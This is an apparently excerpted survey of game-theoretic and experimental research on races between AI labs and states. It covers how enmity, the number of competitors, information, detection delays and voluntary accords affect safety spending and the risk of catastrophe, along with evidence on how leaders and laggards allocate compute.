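*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

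Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. If n teams have the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win. But its own AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams take no risks. A high μ means capabilities vary widely, so a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins. As μ approaches zero, teams abandon safety altogether.

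The table gives the probability of disaster at μ = 2 under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. But more teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then cut the most corners and the winner among many teams is rarely weak. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, so this exception appears where the risk is already low.

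Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team then sets its safety level by the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3, at which the second team could not overtake it even by giving up safety completely. A team that did not know it had a close rival would have no reason to reduce safety so far.

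This argument for secrecy is weaker if the teams can negotiate. In the model, they choose their safety levels once, so they can't use what they know about each other to reach an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

### Dividing resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The firms have limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas models in which a team simply chooses its safety level leave out the resources that safety requires. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to be first, but its AGI is more dangerous. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed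 and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can't happen in Tullock's contest, where a party can always guarantee itself at least zero by making no effort. A firm that drops out of a race to AGI has no such guarantee, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would still harm it.

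Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk reverses at the same critical size. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI safer in one market and more dangerous in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public competitor can each help, but only in some environments.

### A contest over arrival dates

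*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI labs. It models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5 percent, and each lab chooses a share for capability research that stays constant throughout the period.

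In the model, compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Better AI also helps with research, so the same compute produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A lab that puts half its compute into capability research finishes in 18 months. If it puts in a quarter instead, it takes 22.1 months rather than twice as long, because it has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

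The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

where F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slower labs reach each level with more knowledge, but they also spend more time exposed at each level. If they learned nothing about safety over time, slowing down would only make things worse.

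Arriving first helps a lab but does not guarantee that it wins. Gan uses Hirshleifer's difference form with arrival dates in place of efforts, so one lab's odds against another depend on its lead in months:

p1/p2 = e^(κ(T2 − T1))

Here κ is the decisiveness of the contest. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55 percent of the time. The prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps if it loses. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and all three businesses.

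Suppose one of three labs considers taking a month longer. The delay would reduce its expected value by 0.25 percent because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because it is less likely to win the prize. To make up for this, the total hazard would have to fall by 0.0275. But the lab's own research creates only a third of the hazard, so it will accept the delay only if the same delay by all three labs would cut the hazard by 0.0825. If a common rule slowed all three, no lab's chance of winning would fall, and a cut of 0.0025 would be enough.

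The table gives Gan's calculations for labs that race and for two rules that bind every lab. The second row shows what the labs would choose if speed did not affect who won.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
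| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Even with a research share of 0.06 percent, the labs would end up using more than three times as much compute on capability research as the racing labs used at the start, because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. This growth requires investors to keep doubling the labs' compute for almost six years while progress is slow. The last row shows that most of the danger would remain with a one-year delay.

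### How much of the danger the contest explains

Racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow because they want to win the prize and because each counts only a third of the hazard. The share of the excess risk due to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. If a lottery decided the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

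The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives any gain from speed, including a better chance of winning the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

The inputs are judgments about a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chose the κ that would make them do so, rather than measuring how much a lead is worth. This choice attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes don't explain. If κ were half as large, the labs would put only 8 percent of their compute into capability research and the risk would be 49 percent.

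Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8 percent. The contest then explains an average of 44 percent of the gap. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ fits, because labs that count only a third of the hazard would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though they did not cover an 18-month takeoff and so are not directly comparable. Anyone who thinks the full-speed risk is that low should expect labs to go fast even without a prize for being early.

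### More labs, shared findings and one lab's restraint

With two labs instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent, the most it can, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that fragmentation adds to the risk, although their firms share a fixed pool of resources, while Gan's new labs bring their own.

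If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move everyone's arrival date and hazard in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the risk as the whole industry would.

In practice, labs would publish with delays and withhold some findings. Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too. The catastrophe in the model comes from AI that escapes its developers' control, so the calculation also leaves out harm by people who misuse the published findings.

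A single lab that slows down reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about 27 percent of the one a common rule would bring. The other two slow down because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. If one of the three labs makes only a small cut, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that business.

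### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties and no limits on speed.

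Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from going faster. The accord could, however, lead labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would also put all their remaining compute into capability research, leaving none for customers. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

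Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it were 25 percent more productive and the labs kept capability research at 50 percent of compute, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would respond by raising that share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. In the cases Gan tried, this response cancelled 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

Gan's calculation covers audits only as a way to get more or better safety research. An auditor who could stop a lab from training a dangerous model would limit the lab's speed directly. Audits could also show each lab what its rivals are doing, but this would have no effect in Gan's model because the labs choose their research shares once and never respond to each other.

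### When firms can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears, but profits from existing technology continue.

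In one of their examples, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows at 40 percent a year while either firm advances. (They do not specify the unit of time, so the years here are only for illustration.) A firm level with its rival can increase its profit at a rate of 80 percent a year by advancing alone. Of this, 30 percentage points come from better products and 50 from taking customers.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the hazard also reaches 80 percent, after about 3.5 years. At that point, a firm whose rival has just stopped would want to stop too, so each firm knows it can end the race by stopping.

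In this example, the two firms cannot both have stopped before about 1.9 years, which is when a monopolist would stop. Fudenberg and Koh define the monopolist as a firm whose rival never left the starting line. It gains less from advancing than a firm in a close race does, because it already has most of the market. But if the two firms could commit to a common stopping date, they would choose about 1.0 years, when the hazard reaches 30 percent, because neither can take customers from the other when they advance together. So even with perfect information, the firms go further than both would like.

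Now suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the hazard its rival creates. In a second example, the hazard is constant at 100 percent a year, so a disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and it discounts the future at 10 percent. If both firms stop now, each expects future profits worth 10 times its current annual profit. The multiple falls to 1.18 if both race forever, and to 0.74 for a firm that stops if its rival never notices.

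If detection takes long enough, each firm does better to keep racing as long as the other does, and the race can continue until disaster strikes. In this example, the average detection delay would have to exceed 15 years, or about 5 years even with a hazard only slightly above 50 percent a year. Slow detection alone is therefore a weak explanation for endless racing if the danger is this great and both firms know it.

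With faster detection, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. But each firm would like the other to stop first, because the last to stop ends up ahead. As a result, the firms can develop the technology past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, though this overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

### When firms doubt each other

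So far, each firm has been certain that its rival will respond to danger and incentives. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival will never stop, for example because it dismisses the danger. If detection takes two years on average, the second example gives three zones of trust.

| Probability that a rival is willing to stop | Outcome between two firms that are willing to stop |
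|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

In the lowest zone, stopping isn't worthwhile because a firm is too likely to stop alone. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a willing rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. In the highest zone, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise probably keep racing. If each firm is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent. The thresholds are low because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing.

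Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average, two willing firms can both stop at once, because a disaster would probably come before either had proof that the other had stopped. If detection is faster, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops.

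Once detection takes less than about seven months, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly, so stopping first can be worthwhile again. But even with instant detection, the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 30 percent at this level of trust.

These results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If existing AI stays dangerous, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm will stop only if further progress would raise the danger quickly. A severe but constant danger doesn't stop the race, since stopping wouldn't remove it. A higher level of danger can even prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose by continuing.

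### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and there is danger only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research.

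Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' full speed. A firm racing at full speed raises its own profit at 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent a year. Each firm's profit therefore grows at 25 percent a year if both race, and at 12.5 percent if both keep pace with safety research. If being ahead of safety research brings a constant hazard of less than 12.5 percent a year, racing is worth the risk and the firms can't keep to the safe pace. Above 12.5 percent they can, because each knows that if it races, the other will too.

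But racing is also self-sustaining until the hazard reaches 25 percent. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 25 percentage points of profit growth and gets only a temporary break from the hazard. When the hazard is between 12.5 and 25 percent, the firms may therefore either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can keep their latest models secret. With a discount rate of 30 percent and a hazard of 15 percent a year, pacing fails if a firm can hide its progress for more than about 1.2 years before releasing it. At a hazard of 20 percent, the limit is about 4.5 years. Above 25 percent, pacing can be sustained however long a firm can hide its progress. Openness about unreleased models therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

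### Predictions that hold across the models

The table compares the assumptions behind these models.

| Model | What each firm chooses | When the danger arises | Can firms respond to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A safety level | When the winner finishes its AI | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A division of resources between speed and safety | When AGI arrives | No |
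| Gan | A research share | Throughout the takeoff, at every lab | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | While either firm advances | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | A speed at every moment | Whenever the leader is ahead of safety research | Yes |

A greater reward for being ahead makes races more dangerous in models with very different assumptions, so the direction of this effect is much better supported than its size. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity reduces safety, and in Gan's, a higher κ speeds up research. In the first example from *Racing to Ruin*, firms that could not win customers from each other would stop after about 1.0 years rather than 1.9 to 3.5.

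Three of the models also predict that danger increases with the number of competitors, apart from the exception Armstrong and colleagues found. The two models in which firms respond to each other have only two firms, so they can't be used to confirm this.

The models differ on the effects of information partly because the firms in them learn different things. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how much safety they must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has stopped or slowed down, which usually makes it easier for them to do the same. An inspection might reveal both kinds of information, so it would matter whether inspectors could report a lab's speed without revealing how close its rivals are.

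The clearest disagreement is over voluntary restraint. Gan finds that a pledge to go slower would not hold unless it bound every lab, but the labs in his model have no way to punish a rival for breaking it. When labs can see each other's speed and respond, they may keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest if labs can't observe each other, or if the danger is too small to make them hold back. The White House Accord could do more than Gan expects if its auditors reported how fast each lab was moving, but it doesn't require the companies to publish their audit results.

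## Leaders and laggards in AI development

If Hirshleifer's paradox of power applies to AI, a lab or country with fewer resources will put a larger share of them into the race than a richer rival. Economists who study patent races describe an opposing effect, called discouragement, in which a firm that falls behind cuts its effort because it expects to lose. Which effect is stronger also matters for safety, because a trailing lab that can't match its rival's spending may take more risks to match its speed.

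### What the paradox predicts

A poorer lab can fit the paradox of power while spending less than its rival. If one lab spends $24 billion of its $60 billion on the race and another spends $10 billion of its $20 billion, the second spends less than half as much but commits 50 percent of its resources, compared with 40 percent for the first.

Only part of the paradox of power carries over if the prize is external, such as a future market for AI services. As in the oil-field contest at m = 1, two labs that value the market equally would spend the same amount if they could afford to, so the poorer lab would commit a larger share of its resources. But the poorer lab would have no claim on its rival's output, and in the guns-and-grain model such a claim narrows the gap in incomes.

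Being poorer is also different from being behind. A large company with a profitable advertising business may trail a start-up that it could easily outspend. The paradox of power then predicts that the start-up will commit the larger share of its resources because it is poorer, and the discouragement effect predicts the same because the company is behind. The two effects conflict only when the same party is both poorer and behind.

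### Decisiveness and catching up

In the guns-and-grain model, the richer side can increase its lead only if m is above 3. Measuring m for AI is hard, but one indication is how easily a follower can keep up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that try to restrain AI development. In the model, a follower six months behind the leader can stay six months behind with half the leader's compute, even if it learns nothing from the leader. Research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so half the compute gives 71 percent of the leader's capacity, which is what the leader had six months earlier.

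*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a similar result for the takeoff scenario that Gan uses. A lab that starts a year after a full-speed lab can reach every milestone exactly a year behind it while putting only an eighth of its compute into capability research, compared with the full-speed lab's half. This is possible because compute doubles every six months, so the late lab has four times as much at each stage as the leader had. If the late lab also used half its compute, it would finish the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18, and its lag would shrink from 12 months to about 5. This assumes that the late lab's total compute keeps up with the leader's, which a poorer lab might not manage.

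If having twice the compute is equivalent to a six-month lead, then Gan's assumption about how much a lead matters (κ = 0.075) gives the leader odds of about 1.6 to 1. In the ratio form, this corresponds to an m of about 0.65, which is low enough for the paradox to hold. For m to reach 3, a six-month lead would have to give odds of 8 to 1.

Gan did not measure κ, so 0.65 is not an estimate of the real value. But odds of 8 to 1 seem too high for ordinary competition, in which customers can switch when a better model appears. Those odds are more plausible if the leader's AI takes over AI research during those six months.

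Followers can also learn from a leader's products and published research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, this diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, so a shortage of compute mainly slows the final part of catching up. A follower might therefore stay close behind with few resources but still find it hard to overtake. Easy catch-up indicates low decisiveness only if much of the prize is still available when the follower catches up.

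### Budgets and lasting advantages

The paradox also needs a prize small enough that the rivals do not both spend everything they have on it.

AI labs do not put all their resources into research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to research and development. This does not show that the lab was holding back, because serving customers brings in money for later research. Labs can also raise money from investors, who are like the lenders in the earlier example of a very large prize. If investors give the leader better terms, the follower will reach its funding limit first.

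AI seems least likely to meet the condition that an early lead brings no lasting advantage. In Gan's scenario, better AI speeds up research, and the leader gets this benefit first. As in other uneven contests at m = 1, a poorer rival with less effective compute would still match the leader's spending if it could afford to. It would therefore commit a larger share of its resources but be less likely to win.

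### When the follower gives up

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) studied races in which progress depends partly on luck and firms respond to each other as they compete. In its main model, the leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

A simple race between two firms shows why. Each round is a contest with m = 1, and the first firm to win enough rounds gets a prize of 100. Neither firm has a budget limit.

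| Rounds the leader and follower still need to win | Leader's effort in this round | Follower's effort in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (tied) | 25 | 25 |
| 1 and 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

When the firms are tied, each has 100 at stake and expects a net gain of 25. If a follower one round behind wins, it only draws level, which is worth 25 to it. The leader gets 100 if it wins and 25 if it loses, so it has 75 at stake and spends three times as much as the follower. When the follower is two rounds behind, it has almost nothing to gain from the next round, so the leader can also spend less.

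This does not rule out the paradox, because the paradox concerns shares of resources. A follower one round behind still commits a larger share of its resources than the leader does if the leader is more than three times as rich. If the follower is two rounds behind, the leader must be more than 21 times as rich. In this example, the difference in wealth needed to offset the follower's discouragement therefore grows very quickly with the gap in rounds.

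Discouragement is weaker if a follower can jump ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a firm with a chance of pulling ahead competes vigorously, but that a follower should drop out if the leader is sure to stay in front. When progress is certain and leapfrogging is impossible, even a tiny head start can end the race. But if any single breakthrough could win the race, both firms in the example would spend 25 in every round, whatever had happened before.

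Past work can also lead a leader to reduce its effort. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) assumes that old research can still produce the winning discovery, as when bacterial cultures already growing in a laboratory may later yield a result. A firm with many such projects has less need to start new ones. In this model, the follower eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less early on if knowledge brings increasing returns.

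Doraszelski's examples include the race to sequence the human genome. When the company Celera challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project made its target date two years earlier and sped up its work. Celera had started behind but finished a draft first, in 2000.

AI development has features of both cases. A lab's unfinished research project may still succeed if the lab cuts its spending, and in Doraszelski's model this favours the follower. But better AI also makes new research more productive, which gives the leader a reason to keep investing. The model leaves out this effect, because a firm's knowledge stock adds to its chance of success without making its current effort more effective.

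Laboratory evidence on discouragement is mixed. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 subjects played 470 two-player races. In each round, each player chose an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize. When both players invested, each received an extra point from the other's research.

| Position at the start of a round | Average effort in long races | Average effort in short races |
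|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. The order of the three positions matches the theory. The theory also predicts that a follower two or more points behind will invest nothing, but many followers kept investing. Some may have wanted the extra point, but the leader got it too, so it did not help them catch up.

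Daniel Zizzo's earlier test of Harris and Vickers's model, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory less support. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Neither experiment gave one player a larger budget, so they test the effect of falling behind, not the paradox of power.

### Gaining speed by cutting safety

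A lab that can't afford more compute may be able to go faster by cutting safety work. This helps more when the safety work takes time than when it takes compute. In Gan's scenario, moving all of the labs' safety compute to capability research would shorten an 18-month takeoff by only about two weeks. If a lab instead skipped three months of testing before using a new model, it could gain up to three months.

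In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state that is behind in a race will risk a disaster to win. In their model, two states compete to use a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. Each can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster.

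A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers it by e, which measures the enmity between the states. Under the model's assumption that e is below 1, losing is always better than a disaster.

In a simplified case, the laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of winning and an 8 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses. Its payoff from winning is e higher than its payoff from losing, and its payoff from a disaster is 1 − e lower. The gamble is worthwhile if 0.1e is greater than 0.08(1 − e), which requires an enmity e above 0.44. If its chance of winning were only 1 percent, its enmity would have to be above 0.89.

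A laggard gambles only if it hates losing (high enmity) and has a reasonable chance of winning. If such a laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, so the risk of disaster falls. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it waits, and the risk rises when it catches up. A close race can therefore be either safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

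A desperate laggard can also make the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that the leader sometimes deploys a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

Safety research can increase the risk of disaster if it makes a laggard willing to deploy. In the simplified case, a laggard with an enmity of 0.4 would not deploy at a disaster risk of 8 percent. If safety research reduced that risk to 6 percent, the laggard would deploy, and the risk from the laggard would rise from zero to 6 percent. Further improvements would reduce the risk, since the laggard would already be deploying.

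Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this idea too generally, and reducing enmity may be a better approach. Helping the laggard would be a mistake if it were so far behind that it was not yet tempted to gamble.

Laggards can also become either reckless or resigned in other models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also note that a state that learns it is far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the laggard becomes desperate when states are confident that superintelligence is possible and do not think a catastrophe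 would harm them much. Moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases.

### An experiment on unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people balance speed and safety. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

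In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe choices created a risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the fraction of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that varied between groups.

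| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. They also predicted that people's attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but found no evidence of this. Participants chose the unsafe option significantly more often at 10 percent, but the researchers added that group later, and South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two groups. The comparison is therefore less reliable than if the researchers had assigned people to all three groups at once.

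The rules help explain why unsafe choices stayed common even at 90 percent. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose safe development, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. But if both players always chose unsafe development, each would expect about 7 tokens from the race, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development.

Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. This is the finding in the paper's title, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, the estimate had the opposite sign.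 The main analysis also implies that a larger lead made players who had just made an unsafe choice more likely to make another.

The rival's behaviour predicted a player's unsafe choices much better than race position did. An unsafe choice by the rival roughly doubled the odds that the player would make one in the next round. This pattern could come from retaliation, imitation or fear of losing. It fits the models of Fudenberg and Koh, in which each firm's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects from the other. Fernández Domingos and Han decided to study race position and the rival's behaviour only after their original predictions had failed, so both findings need a new test.

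The experiment also differs from a race to dangerous AI in who bears the risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose had little to fear from unsafe development and earned more in every round by choosing it. A catastrophe that harmed everyone would give a trailing lab more reason to be careful. All the players had the same resources, so the experiment can't show whether poorer competitors commit a larger share of theirs.

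### What labs and countries spend

The way labs divide their compute gives a rough test of the paradox of power. If capability research counts as fighting effort and serving customers counts as productive effort, the paradox predicts that smaller labs will devote a larger share of their compute to research.

According to estimates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic put about 60 percent of its compute spending into research and development in 2025, compared with about half at OpenAI. Anthropic was then the smaller company, so this fits the paradox of power. But OpenAI's share fell from about three quarters in 2024, a bigger change than the 2025 gap between the companies. The estimates also come from different sources, and a comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of size from differences in their products.

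According to Anthropic's figures, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to paying customers in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. The other 73 percent or more includes research, free users and internal use, so it is not directly comparable with the estimates for 2025.

Comparing labs' spending with their revenue would be a poor test of the paradox of power, because young companies in many industries spend more than they earn, even without a close rival. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $5 billion raises another $10 billion from investors and spends all $15 billion on AI, while a large company spends $75 billion out of revenue of $300 billion. The start-up spends three times its revenue and the large company spends a quarter, which resembles the paradox but could simply reflect the start-up's age. The start-up's resources also include the money it raised,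 and how much it can raise depends partly on whether investors think it is ahead.

Comparing the United States and China by AI investment as a share of national income has similar problems. A larger share in the poorer country would fit the paradox of power, and a smaller one would fit discouragement, but trade restrictions could produce either result. Stafford and colleagues note that the United States tightened restrictions on chip exports to China in 2022, while the Chinese state invested heavily in China's chip industry. China might spend less on AI because it can't buy the chips it wants, or more because it has to replace them with more expensive ones.

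Much of the American spending also comes from companies that sell worldwide, so it reflects the profits they expect from global sales as well as any contest with China. A better test would measure how each side's spending changes when its rival's position improves or worsens, while its own funding and access to chips stay the same.

### How much of the spending is wasted

Even accurate figures for AI investment would not measure rent dissipation, because labs can use the same chips for research one month and to serve customers the next. Serving paying customers produces something they value. Research can also benefit customers by improving the models they use, although some research is wasted if several labs make the same discovery separately.

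Labs may also serve customers partly to win the race, for example by offering a free service to gain users before their rivals do. This makes it hard to say how much of a lab's compute spending is fighting effort, even when the split between research and serving customers is known.

A lab that loses the race can still use its chips for other work or rent them out. This may lead labs to invest more, so that they waste as much as they would if the chips were useless after the race, as in the earlier example of contestants who recovered half their spending.
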